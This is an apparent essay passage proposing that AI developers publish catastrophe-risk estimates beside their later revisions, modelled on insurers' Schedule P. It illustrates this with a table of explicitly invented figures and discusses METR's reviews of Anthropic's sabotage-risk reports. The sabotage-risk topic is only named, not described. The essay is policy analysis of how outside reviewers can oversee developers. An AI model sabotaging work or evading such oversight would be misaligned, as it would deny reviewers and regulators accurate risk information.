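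Gyges is right that a reviewer without authority can't make a developer change its verdict. But a reviewer doesn't need that authority to detect bias, as long as it can publish its findings, and METR did publish a stricter view of the research threshold than Anthropic's. His point about social ties is harder to answer, because people who share colleagues and assumptions may also share mistakes. A second reviewer with different ties, working from the same data, would help show whether METR is lenient.

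### A Schedule P for AI risk

A developer could also publish each estimate beside its later revisions, as US insurers do. The table below uses invented figures to show the estimated chance that the models a developer had in use in a given year would cause a catastrophe.

| Models in use during | Estimate at end of 2026 | Estimate at end of 2027 | Estimate at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
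| 2027 | | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2028 | | | 1.4% |

The entry for a past year is the developer's current estimate of how likely a catastrophe was that year, given what it has since learned about its models and safeguards, rather than a record of whether one happened. Anthropic made this kind of revision when it found the gap in its filters.

The developer has raised every earlier estimate, so a reader should expect the 1.4% for 2028 to rise as well, even though it is slightly lower than the 2027 estimate in the final column. Separate reports on new models would hide this pattern, because readers couldn't tell whether a higher estimate meant that the risk had grown or that the developer was correcting an earlier underestimate.

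The first versions of risk reports would have to stay in the record. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the later one. METR also wrote two reviews of the February assessment of automated research. The second review omits two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of a survey, and METR recommends reading the first.

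The table would be more useful if developers stated the assumptions behind each figure, as Marais and Grove propose for actuaries. A developer could then test the assumed failure rate of its filters, for example, against attacks it hadn't used to make the estimate, though it couldn't test an assumption about how a future model will behave.

A developer could look accurate by leaving its old estimates unchanged, as an insurer can by leaving a low reserve unchanged for years. It could also start with high estimates and take credit for lowering them, or change its definitions so that the columns of estimates are no longer comparable. Regulators could require it to apply the old definitions alongside the new ones, and have an outsider produce the estimates in the final column.

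The main weakness of an AI developer's table would remain, because every column would still be an estimate. In Schedule P, payments gradually replace the insurer's estimate, and after ten years most of the figure is money the insurer has paid.
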